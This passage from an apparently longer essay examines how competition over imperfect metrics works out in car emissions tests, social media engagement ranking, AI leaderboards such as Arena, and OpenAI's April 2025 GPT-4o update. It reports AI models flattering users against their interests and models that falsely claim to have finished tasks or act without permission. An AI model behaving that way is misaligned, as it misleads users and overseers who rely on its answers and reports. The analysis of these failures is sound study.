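These changes were slow. The EU took ten years from announcing its CO2 limits to introducing a better fuel test, and will have taken more than twenty to correct the ratings of all plug-in hybrids if the latest delay is approved. China published cities' own air readings for about 12 years before it began to replace them. Growth had helped provincial leaders' careers since at least the 1980s, but sulphur dioxide became a main criterion for judging them only in 2005. The move to road tests was the fastest, taking about two years from Volkswagen's confession, and was helped by a public scandal and a test already in preparation.

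Every fix relied on a measurement that the competitors did not control, such as fuel cards, portable instruments in the boot of a car or satellites. But independent measurement was not enough by itself. New cars in Europe have had monitors since 2021, yet the gap between laboratory and road figures for plug-in hybrids has grown every year since, because makers' targets still depend on the laboratory figure. EU law requires the Commission to consider lowering a maker's target if the gap grows, which would make the gap count against the maker, but the adjustment would not start before 2030.

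The authority must also want the unmeasured good strongly enough to impose a burden on everyone. The EU can set one test for all cars sold in its market, so an honest maker need not fear competing there with rivals tested under softer rules. But the EU also wants a successful car industry, and competing makers can lobby together for a delay. China's leaders could change the criteria for promoting every mayor with one decision, but the old measure lasted so long because they had wanted growth themselves.

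Competitors with no authority above them, such as states competing over AI, would have to agree on the measure, admit inspectors and find some way to punish each other. Outsiders can still do part of this by taking their own measurements. American embassies and consulates ran air monitors in five Chinese cities, and *Local monitoring stations under-report air pollution in China* describes significant differences between the American readings and those of the local governments. Anyone could compare the two sets of readings, but only the Chinese authorities could replace a city's monitors or dismiss the officials who had tampered with them.

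## Social platforms competing for engagement

Unlike European car makers, which had to pass a test that somebody else had designed, a social platform chooses its own metric and can change it at any time. Most large platforms have chosen engagement, meaning recorded user activity such as clicks, replies, time spent and return visits. Users pay nothing and advertisers pay for their attention, so engagement is close to what a platform sells. It doesn't measure whether people think their time was well spent, or how the service affects their health or politics.

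### How a feed is ranked

When somebody opens a social media app, software picks a few posts from a very large number. For each candidate post, it predicts how likely the user is to take various actions. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter predicted ten actions, including replying and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals first.

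Suppose a like is worth 1 point and a reply 10. A holiday photo with a 30 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply scores 0.3 + 0.1, or 0.4. An insulting post about a politician, with a 5 per cent chance of a like and an 8 per cent chance of a reply, scores 0.05 + 0.8, or 0.85. The insulting post therefore ranks higher, even if the likely reply is a complaint.

Engineers try out new weights in A/B tests, which compare a random group of users on the new version with another group on the old one. These tests usually last one to two weeks, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), an account of a workshop where staff from seven platforms met academics. Some companies also withhold a team's new features from a group of users for six to twelve months to measure their combined effect.

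A two-week test can measure clicks because users produce them constantly. Measuring satisfaction requires a survey, and most ranking changes affect the answers too little for a test to detect reliably. Effects on well-being or political polarisation are smaller still, typically below a twentieth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people differ) after one to six months. An average can also hide harm to a few people. For example, diet videos may harm somebody with an eating disorder even if they are harmless to most users.

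A platform that gave up this kind of ranking would lose some of its users' time. In experiments in 2020, users who were moved to a roughly chronological feed spent 20 per cent less time on Facebook and 10 per cent less on Instagram over three months. The chronological feed was not obviously better for them, either. The share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70 per cent on Facebook, whose normal ranking also included penalties for low quality.

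### Facebook's change of 2018

In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would rank posts by "meaningful social interactions", to favour conversation among friends and family over passive watching and reading. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on the site. At the end of the month he reported that changes already made, including showing fewer viral videos, had reduced use by about 50 million hours a day. Facebook appears to have made this correction on its own.

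But comments and shares are engagement too, and people comment on things that make them angry. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal published internal documents in which Facebook's researchers warned that the new ranking was rewarding outrage. European political parties had told the company that they were posting more attacks because of it. The newspaper also reported that Facebook had a more self-interested motive for the change, because users had been commenting and sharing less. Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing since long before it existed, and that a ranking change did not cause them. This responds to the charge that Facebook divided society, but not to the narrower charge that its feed encouraged people to post divisive material.

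Facebook's own experiments found little effect on users. Cunningham and colleagues report that 0.5 per cent more people gave the highest satisfaction rating under the new ranking. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a group who had gone without it for six months. These experiments could not settle the complaint about political parties, because a party that became nastier would affect both groups. In 2021 Facebook stopped promoting political posts based on the comments and shares it expected them to get, which suggests it accepted part of the criticism.

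By then TikTok was drawing people away with an endless feed of short videos, chosen mainly by predicted interest rather than by whom the user followed. Facebook launched an imitation, Reels, on Instagram in August 2020, and YouTube followed with Shorts. In February 2022 Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, reported the first quarterly fall in Facebook's daily users, and Zuckerberg named TikTok as a competitor. Meta kept promoting Reels even though they then earned less advertising money per minute than its older formats, and by 2022 it was building its products around the passive video it had cut back on in 2018.

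This is good evidence of competitive pressure but weaker evidence of neglect, because many people like short videos. Users could also push back. In July 2022, after users complained, Instagram withdrew a full-screen version of its feed and temporarily cut the number of recommended posts.

### What users say they want

Engagement would be a fair metric if people engaged with what they valued. Milli and colleagues tested whether they do in a study of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown, and the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

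The tweets selected by Twitter's algorithm expressed more anger than those in the chronological list, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling somewhat worse about their political opponents. Participants still liked the algorithm's selection slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. They preferred the chronological list only for political tweets, by 0.18. Engagement seems to have been a tolerable guide to what people wanted from Twitter in general, but a bad guide to which political tweets they wanted.

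Ranking posts by what users say they want might not fix political hostility either. When the researchers re-ranked the same tweets by participants' stated preferences, anger and hostility fell. But most of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The re-ranking used only about 20 tweets per person, half of them chosen by Twitter's algorithm. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users overall.

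A second kind of gap concerns whether people want the platform at all. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which American college students could earn or spend real money. In an earlier version (Bursztyn and colleagues, 2023), students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while everyone else stayed on it, and $47 to give up Instagram. But they would have paid $28 for everybody at their college, themselves included, to leave TikTok, and $10 for everybody to leave Instagram. Judged in the usual way, by the first pair of figures alone, both products would seem to be worth a lot to the students.

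Someone who quits while their friends stay misses the jokes and the invitations, so the $59 partly reflects how much people mind being left out. People generally ask more to give something up than they would pay to get it, but that can't explain why they would pay to be rid of it. College students may be an extreme case, since their friends are nearby and use the same apps.

This trap is among users rather than firms, but it weakens one of the counterforces, which is that dissatisfied customers leave. A seller of bad food loses each customer who finds out the food is bad. But students who would all prefer that nobody used TikTok keep using it as long as the others do, and the company counts each of their visits as a success.

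### Rivalry over scarce attention

More competition sounds like the natural remedy. Ichihashi and Kim (2022), in *Addictive Platforms*, show that it can make matters worse. In their model each platform first chooses *d*, the addictiveness of its service. A user sees these choices, decides which platforms to join, and divides her attention among them, up to a limit *A*. Her payoff is

Σ u(aₖ, dₖ) − C(Σ aₖ)

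where *a*ₖ is the attention she gives platform *k*, *u* is what she gets from it, and *C* is the cost of attention, such as lost sleep. The platform's revenue equals *a*ₖ. A higher *d* lowers *u* but raises the benefit of one more minute. A game that takes away your points if you skip a day is a worse game to own, but it is harder to put down.

A rival affects this choice in two ways. The user can refuse to join an unpleasant platform and still have somewhere to go, which discourages addictiveness. But each platform can now also take time from the other, which encourages it. The outcome depends largely on whether there is spare attention to capture. Ichihashi and Kim illustrate the model with u = 1 − e^−(a − d) and C = 0.5*a*, and solving it for two values of *A* gives these results:

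| Attention available | Addictiveness, one platform | User's payoff, one platform | Addictiveness, two platforms | User's payoff, two platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

When the user has 0.5 units of attention available, she would spend all of it anyway, so a monopolist gains nothing by making its service addictive. Two rivals split the same total, and each tries to increase its share. When she has 1 unit, a monopolist can get more of her time by making its service more addictive, and it does so until the service is barely worth joining. In that case, adding a second platform makes the user better off.

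In the first row, if both platforms dropped to zero addictiveness, each would keep half of the user's attention and her payoff would rise to 0.19. If only one did, it would lose a tenth of its attention to the other. The platforms here have no reason to object to a joint correction, but they don't profit from one. The situation becomes a full competitive trap when addictive features are expensive enough to develop, because every platform would then profit from an agreed cap that saved it the money it was spending to take users from the rest.

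In the model, a legal limit on how long people may use a service can also help, because it removes the platform's reward for making the service addictive. A flat subscription can help too, because the platform then earns nothing from extra minutes of use, although users are sometimes worse off after paying the fee.

These results assume that absorbing features make a service worse. If a feature makes a service both more absorbing and more enjoyable, competition produces more of that feature and users gain. The model also assumes that people understand what they are joining and can refuse to join. A child who joins at nine does not understand this, and a student whose friends are all on the app may feel unable to refuse. Competition protects the user in the second row of the table only because she can refuse, so it would probably protect the child and the student much less.

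A platform can neglect quality even when it has no rivals. *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (2026) describes how a general rise in advertising profits can lead a single platform to invest less in the quality of its content.

### When better content keeps users

Platforms have found that demoting some kinds of low-quality content increases user activity in the long run. Cunningham and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment that removed many of the quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users, notably the penalties for clickbait and for pages stuffed with adverts. After a month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

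When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in the comparison group. Meta's analysts have similarly reported that people who received far fewer notifications used Facebook less at first, but that the loss disappeared over about a year.

A disappointing headline attracts clicks immediately, but the drop in visits from disappointed readers shows up only later. A two-week test would have favoured the wrong version in all of these cases. This part of the gap therefore looks more like a measurement mistake than a problem that competition forces on companies, and a patient company can fix it alone and benefit. This also supports Christiano's point that firms do well when their short-term measures reflect long-term ones.

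Platforms have also begun to ask users directly. Five of the seven at the workshop were surveying users about individual posts, asking, for example, whether a post was worth their time. Few people answer, so software predicts how everyone else would have answered. At one platform, the predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with real answers. Even so, when Facebook used such predictions to rank political posts in a 15-day test in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models was associated with better long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this. Platform staff supplied much of this account, and they may have been more willing to discuss corrections that benefited the business than ones that didn't.

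A platform might also lose the people who make it worth visiting. *Platform Competition with User-Generated Content* (2025) models users who care about quality and write the better posts. If heavy advertising drives them out, the remaining content gets worse and more people leave. This would give platforms a reason to limit advertising, provided they noticed the decline before it had gone too far.

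Retention figures don't distinguish contented users from those who return out of a habit they regret. Optional settings do little to help the second group. In one Meta test, the company's choice of default mattered far more than the option itself: 0.72 per cent of people hid the like counts on posts when they had to switch the feature on, but 35 per cent left them hidden when that was the default.

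Platforms have reduced low-quality content without their competitors doing the same and kept their users, at least where poor quality would eventually have annoyed people into leaving. YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos is the clearest example. Facebook's 2018 change is harder to judge. The company had more daily users at the end of that year than at the start, but it was still growing in much of the world for other reasons, and it had replaced one form of engagement with another.

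The trap remains mostly untested for harms that don't drive people away, such as anger about politics or a teenager's lost sleep, because no platform in this evidence accepted a lasting loss to reduce them. Students' unwillingness to leave Instagram while others stayed also suggests that a big platform has more room than most firms to try to reduce such harms, because its users lose so much by leaving. Users can still move their time to a rival without closing their accounts, as many did when TikTok arrived. Meta was under real pressure, but it is hard to rule out that it could have withstood the effects of more restraint and preferred not to try.

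### Juries and regulators

Until recently, platforms paid little in court for neglecting these harms. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta and YouTube Found Guilty of Child Addiction*, the jurors treated infinite scroll, autoplay, beauty filters and algorithmic recommendations as a design defect. They awarded $6 million, with Meta to pay 70 per cent. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for harming children's mental health and concealing what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms.

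Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, said they would appeal the Los Angeles verdict. Meta argued that nobody can link teenagers' mental health to a single app. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026).

A $6 million award would not change how Meta designs its products, but more than 2,000 similar claims were pending in California. The same award in every case would total over $12 billion. Another case against Meta began in August, and Hutchinson (2026), in *Will Meta be found guilty of driving social media addiction?*, puts the possible damages at up to $1 trillion, far more than any jury has awarded so far.

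The EU is trying to change the products themselves. Its Digital Services Act makes large platforms assess and reduce the risks they create, and allows fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. In February 2026 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's endless supply of new videos puts people into "autopilot mode" and breaks the law (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). TikTok called the findings "categorically false". In July the Commission made similar preliminary findings about Facebook and Instagram. Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026) covers what it asked of Meta.

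On 6 November the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's main feed can keep showing people videos about sadness or weight loss, and that the algorithm ranking the feed puts viewing time ahead of users' stated wish to see less of something. The Commission's suggested remedies include giving more weight to those wishes and no longer using viewing time to choose videos, according to Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful 'rabbit hole' recommendations*. TikTok told Reuters that the findings were "fundamentally inaccurate", as Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* reports.

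None of these European findings is final, and Isola (2026) points out in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA* that "addictive design" still has no precise definition. The Commission is also proceeding company by company, so one platform could have to change its feed while its rivals keep theirs, even though the same law covers all the largest platforms. If the Commission banned infinite scroll, a platform could still find other ways to hold people's attention. Removing viewing time from the ranking would address the cause more directly, but the Commission would need to inspect the system to know whether the company had done it.

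## AI developers competing on public leaderboards

AI developers have less control over their metrics than social platforms do, because outsiders do much of the scoring. A leaderboard is a public ranking of AI models by their scores on a shared test or by users' votes. The best-known ranking by votes, Arena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It was first called Chatbot Arena and later LMArena.

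### How votes become a ranking

A visitor to Arena types in a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Counting each model's wins would be unfair, because a model that had faced weak opponents would look strong. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks players in sports and online games. It gives each AI model a rating *R*, and the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

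P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two models with equal ratings each win half the time, and a model with a 100-point lead wins 64 per cent of the time. Arena's software calculates the ratings that best fit all the votes, so two models can be compared even if they have never been matched against each other. If A beats B 64 per cent of the time and B beats C equally often, A's rating will be 200 points above C's, which implies that A would beat C 76 per cent of the time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the method needs an unbiased sample of each model's contests.

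A fixed benchmark gives every model the same questions and marks the answers against a key, so a model's score doesn't depend on its rivals. But the questions may end up in the models' training data, and once most models get most of them right, the scores no longer separate good models from better ones. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) reports that models surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, within 18 months of its release. Arena avoids part of this problem because visitors keep bringing new questions. However, a vote records only which answer somebody preferred, and people may prefer an answer that is wrong or flattering.

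### What a high rank brings

Willison's *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025) claims that investors were using Arena's scores to evaluate billions of dollars of investment. Singh and colleagues describe Arena's influence on the press, the industry and academia as enormous. Neither source estimates how much money a higher ranking is worth.

Usage data give a rough idea of how much business a high ranking brings. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) matched Arena's ratings with traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. Models within 150 points of the leader handled 70 per cent of the traffic. But good models would attract more use even without a leaderboard, and 150 points is a wide band. In the October 2026 ranking published in IT之家's *Arena 公布新一轮 AI 大模型周榜* (2026),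 only 49 points separated first place from thirtieth. The data suggest that a model has to be good to win much business, but they don't show that first place brings more business than tenth.

In September 2025 Arena began selling AI companies and other businesses detailed evaluations based on its users' feedback. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this service was bringing in $100 million a year by June 2026. Investors later valued Arena at $3.1 billion, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200M at a $3.1B valuation*. Arena now earns money from companies it ranks, although they are buying information and not a place in the ranking. They would hardly spend so much if users' preferences didn't matter to them.

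### Publishing the best of many variants

Singh and colleagues examined two million Arena contests and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that some companies tested several unreleased variants of a model under code names and then published only the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025 they identified 27 variants from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. They found none from university labs.

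A single die roll averages 3.5, while the highest of ten rolls averages about 5.8, even though the dice are no better. Reporting only the highest-rated of several model variants has the same effect, because a rating based on a limited number of votes is partly luck. For variants that are all equally good, the table shows how many points the highest rating exceeds the true one by on average, assuming the errors follow a normal distribution.

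| Variants tested | Excess with a margin of error of ±20 | Excess with a margin of error of ±10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 15 | 8 |
| 27 | 20 | 10 |
| 50 | 22 | 11 |

Singh's team tried this on Arena itself by submitting two identical copies of a model from Cohere, the AI company where most of the team worked. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Cohere competes on the leaderboard, so it had an interest in the findings, as the paper acknowledges.

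LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the two identical copies of the model had overlapping margins of error, so their scores were not meaningfully different. That is correct, but a developer that publishes only the higher score takes advantage of this kind of error.

LMArena's better argument was that a model keeps collecting votes after release, which dilute its early luck. If 3,000 lucky votes are followed by 3,000 ordinary ones, half the excess score remains, and after 27,000 ordinary votes only a tenth does. LMArena estimated that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes would initially add about 11 points, close to the last figure in the table. Singh and colleagues' simulation produced much larger gains, though their paper gives about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 for twenty in another. LMArena objected that they had chosen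 the spread of the variants' scores arbitrarily.

Gains that large are possible only if voters really like some variants much more than others. New votes would not remove this advantage, because people do prefer the chosen variant's answers. LMArena sees this as a benefit, since a good benchmark should help a company find its best model. Customers benefit only if the variant voters prefer is also better at the work customers want done.

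Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on the same amount of data but varied how much of it came from Arena. Raising Arena's share from zero to 70 per cent increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test that resembles Arena, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but did little for other tasks. LMArena replied that the experiment doesn't show what would happen on the leaderboard, because ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge. Even so, the experiment suggests that a developer can make a model much better at Arena-style questions without making it much better at anything else. The model's other abilities didn't clearly fall, so this looks more like a missed opportunity than neglect.

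### Unequal exposure and the new rules

Some companies' models also appeared in far more contests than others. The highest daily share of Arena's contests for any single model from Google or OpenAI was 34 per cent, compared with 3.3 per cent for one from Reka, a small start-up. More contests give a company a more precise rating and more of the public's questions to learn from. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 per cent of all Arena's data and Google 19.2 per cent.

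LMArena said it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. It also said that the paper undercounted open models and that they made up 40.9 per cent of the leaderboard, not 8.8 per cent. The disagreement is mostly about which models count as open. Singh and colleagues put fully open-source models at 8.9 per cent of the data, and models that people can download but whose makers keep other parts private at 29.7 per cent, for a total of 38.6 per cent.

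LMArena denied favouring large companies in private testing. It said any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that Cohere had tested nine models since January 2025. Singh and colleagues say Cohere had never tested privately before then, and that its variants on the main leaderboard were part of their experiment.

The rules had been public since March 2024, when LMSYS (2024), the research group then running the site, announced that it would rank only models that outsiders could use. This kept out models nobody could check, but it also meant that the scores of discarded variants never appeared. In its reply, LMArena promised to state explicitly in future rules that everyone could test several variants, which suggests that the old rules were unclear on this.

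In September, LMArena (2025) published rules that made a privately tested model's score preliminary until the model had collected enough new votes after release. It also promised a public list of retired models. Models with higher ratings still appeared in more contests. Under the rules of April 2026, Arena (2026) typically gives every public model an equal chance of appearing, though it may show new or leading models more often.

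These changes address part of the criticism. Singh and colleagues also asked Arena to publish every private score and to limit each company to a small number of private variants, perhaps three at a time. The 2026 rules do neither, and a company can still withdraw an unreleased model during testing. Arena would have to impose both measures on companies that may be its paying customers.

### Llama 4

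When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, the version of its Maverick model on the LMArena leaderboard was not the one people could download. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison 2025). It published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, added the downloadable version to the site and said it would change its rules. Even if the customised version was excellent, its score was a poor guide to the model customers could get.

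Arena has since tightened its rules for models it ranks before public release. The developer must confirm in writing that the model it will release is identical to the one Arena tested. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.

The episode embarrassed Meta, but its financial cost is hard to estimate, because customers who avoided Llama 4 may have distrusted Meta's claims or simply preferred other models. Leaderboard voters don't know whose answers they are judging, so neither a famous name nor a bad reputation affects a model's score, and any lasting penalty has to come from buyers. In October 2026 Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was ninth on the leaderboard.

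### Small gaps between many models

In October 2026, the top ten models had ratings between 1494 and 1525. The first would beat the tenth in only about 54 per cent of votes. Ten extra points would have put the tenth model level with the third. According to the earlier calculation, a developer would gain about that much by picking the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants, with a margin of error of ±10.

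The same crowding makes it look riskier for a developer to correct the problem alone. If the leading developer gave up 50 points to improve something that voters can't see, its model would still win 43 per cent of contests against its former equal, but it would fall from first to about thirtieth. The drop in rating might hardly matter to a customer who saw it, but one who looked only at the ranking might never consider the model. Raman and colleagues found that the gap between the leader and the tenth model shrank by 53 per cent between July 2024 and September 2026, and the gap to the fiftieth by 66 per cent. Losing a given number of points therefore moves a developer down more places than it used to.

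### Which abilities attract investment?

Raman and colleagues model this competition as a game in which each developer divides its investment among several capabilities, such as coding and mathematics. Developer *i*'s payoff is

uᵢ = average over rivals j of [Σₖ wₖ·σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)] − c(Σₖ xᵢₖ)

Here θᵢₖ is how good the developer's model is at capability *k*, and wₖ is that capability's weight in the evaluation. The function σ turns a lead over a rival into a chance of winning, much as Arena's formula does. The developer invests xᵢₖ in each capability, and *c* is the cost of its total investment.

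Under this formula, a developer will not invest in a capability with a weight of zero for its own sake, because doing so would cost money without changing the chances of winning. The capability can still improve as a by-product. For example, training a model to write code might also make it better at following a legal argument, in which case the two would be complements in Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms. Unlike the teacher in their example, the developers in this model do no unrewarded work for pleasure, so real developers may neglect less than the formula implies.

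A developer may not invest in a capability even when the evaluation gives it positive weight. In one of Raman and colleagues' examples, two developers compete on an evaluation that weights two capabilities equally. Each developer is four times as productive as the other at one of the capabilities, and invests only in that one. Developers with similar strengths tend to produce similar models. If the evaluation rewards even a tiny lead heavily enough, there may be no stable outcome, because a developer that falls behind can always gain by investing enough to overtake its rival.

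Raman and colleagues followed eight categories on Arena from March 2024 to September 2026 and found that developers improved more where they were further behind. For each additional 10 points by which a developer trailed its best rival in a category, its next leading model improved by 4.8 points more. The result barely changed when they corrected for unluckily low ratings, which exaggerate both the original gap and the later improvement. The study covers only the 12 developers with enough releases to analyze.

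Developers also kept some distinct strengths and weaknesses. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer did either better in every quarter than its overall strength would predict or worse in every quarter. Cohere, for example, did better than expected in creative writing, and Anthropic did worse than expected in English.

These findings are good evidence against the fear that a shared leaderboard will make every model the same. They are much weaker evidence about neglect, because Arena measures all eight categories. Raman and colleagues also caution that they have not shown the leaderboard caused developers to catch up. A company might instead have fixed its model's weak mathematics because customers complained.

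### Who chooses the weights?

Raman and colleagues model how developers respond to the weights an evaluator sets, while Esposito and Zhang consider who the evaluator is. Whoever designs a benchmark decides which abilities count and when to retire old questions, so a developer with influence over the design can favour its own strengths. It can do this without tampering with scores by leaving out an ability, which amounts to giving it a weight of zero. The more investors, customers or regulators rely on a benchmark, the more a company gains from influencing it.

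They also expect good benchmarks to be scarce. As models improve, only the hardest questions distinguish the best models from the others, and few experts can write such questions. Whoever pays for them receives only part of the benefit, because everyone can use the results. In data from micro1, a company that supplies experts for AI training and evaluation, professionals earned more than in their main jobs, and this premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. This supports the claim that the experts are scarce, though micro1 benefits if people believe it. *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (Lambert, 2026) similarly complains that although raising scores is expensive, developers know how to do it far better than anyone knows how to build a meaningful test.

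A developer can also stop supporting a benchmark it thinks is misleading. In 2026 OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix bugs in real software, and then publicly stopped supporting it. This is the closest any developer in these cases came to correcting the problem on its own, but OpenAI risked little. It gave up a score it could advertise, while its models remained just as good at coding and it could point customers to other tests. It would have risked more by continuing to compete on the benchmark and accepting a lower score for the sake of something the benchmark missed. The withdrawal therefore shows that a company can reject a metric without waiting for its rivals, but it is weak evidence about how much a company would lose by accepting a lower score.

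### Secret questions, customers' trials and usage

Esposito and Zhang want evaluators to keep their current questions secret but publish how they choose questions, who governs the benchmark and when they retire old material. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train on the answers, but buyers then have to trust the evaluator, so its independence matters more. Secrecy also gives developers no reason to improve an ability that the evaluator decided not to test.

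Customers can fill some of that gap with their own trials. A law firm could give several models contracts that its lawyers have already reviewed, and count the clauses each one misreads. This rewards developers for quality that public rankings don't measure, if the firm can recognise a mistake. But Esposito and Zhang point out that companies each pay to solve much the same problem without sharing what they learn. A small firm that can't afford a trial will probably look at the rankings instead.

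Usage data show which models customers chose after some experience with them. On OpenRouter, use became more widely spread between January 2025 and August 2026. The effective number of models in use, a measure that gives little weight to rarely used ones, rose by a factor of 2.4, and the same measure for developers rose by a factor of 2.7. If customers had bought whatever ranked first, use should have become more concentrated. But OpenRouter handles only part of the market, and some of its traffic comes from software that picks the model automatically. Price also affects which models customers choose. In October the leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, cost a fifth as much as Claude Fable 5, which was in fourth place. Usage figures also don't reveal errors that customers never noticed.

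Arena has recently begun to rank models on some of these less visible failings. UA.News reports that a new category covers acting without permission, attributing statements to the wrong source and falsely claiming to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models led the category's preliminary ranking, although none was in the overall top ten in October. If customers care about this ranking, developers will have a commercial reason to reduce those failings, but also to make them harder to detect.

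## Chatbots tuned to user approval

A company that runs a chatbot can learn from its own users which answers people like, without a public leaderboard. Users can give ChatGPT's answers a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and its maker, OpenAI, can see how many of them come back the next day. Neither figure shows whether an answer was right or the advice was good. Most people enjoy agreement, so a chatbot trained on their approval may drift into sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests.

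### The April 2025 update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. During one stage of training, the model answers sample requests, and OpenAI scores the answers on several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the chatbot's memory and used fresher data.

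Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A change in weights can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer about a bad business plan scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts for 10 per cent of the total, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.76 to 0.63, but if it counts for 40 per cent, the flattering answer does, at 0.72 to 0.64.

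The update did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some of the experts who talk to each new model before release thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to choose between the good test results and the impressions of a few experts, and it decided to release the update.

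OpenAI finished releasing the new model on Friday 25 April. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode. In that account, OpenAI blamed its excessive focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In a longer account published on 2 May, it also promised to test for sycophancy and to block a release over bad behaviour even if the A/B tests looked good.

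### What employees told reporters

The New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) later gave a more commercial version of events, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some anonymous. It reported that by April the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure of success. Four employees said users in the A/B test preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

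The two accounts differ on what the company knew. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told the newspaper that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss the problem. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests, but according to the employees, someone had noticed the problem before release. It was also possible to measure sycophancy, since Anthropic, a rival developer, had built a test for it in 2022.

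The rollback was also less complete than it looked. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, called GG, which was one of the updates that Sam Altman, its chief executive, had called too sycophantic. According to the newspaper, OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. The company therefore removed the worst of the flattery but kept some of it to preserve abilities that were easier to measure.

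The reporters found nearly 50 people who had suffered mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Such cases can't show how often the chatbot made a crisis worse, or whether the crisis would have happened anyway. OpenAI had also worked with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on a month-long study of 981 people, in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because lonely people use chatbots more, but the result is still a reason to doubt that heavy use means users are doing well. OpenAI's spokesperson defended the company's attention to return visits, saying they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

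### A colder model, then a warmer one

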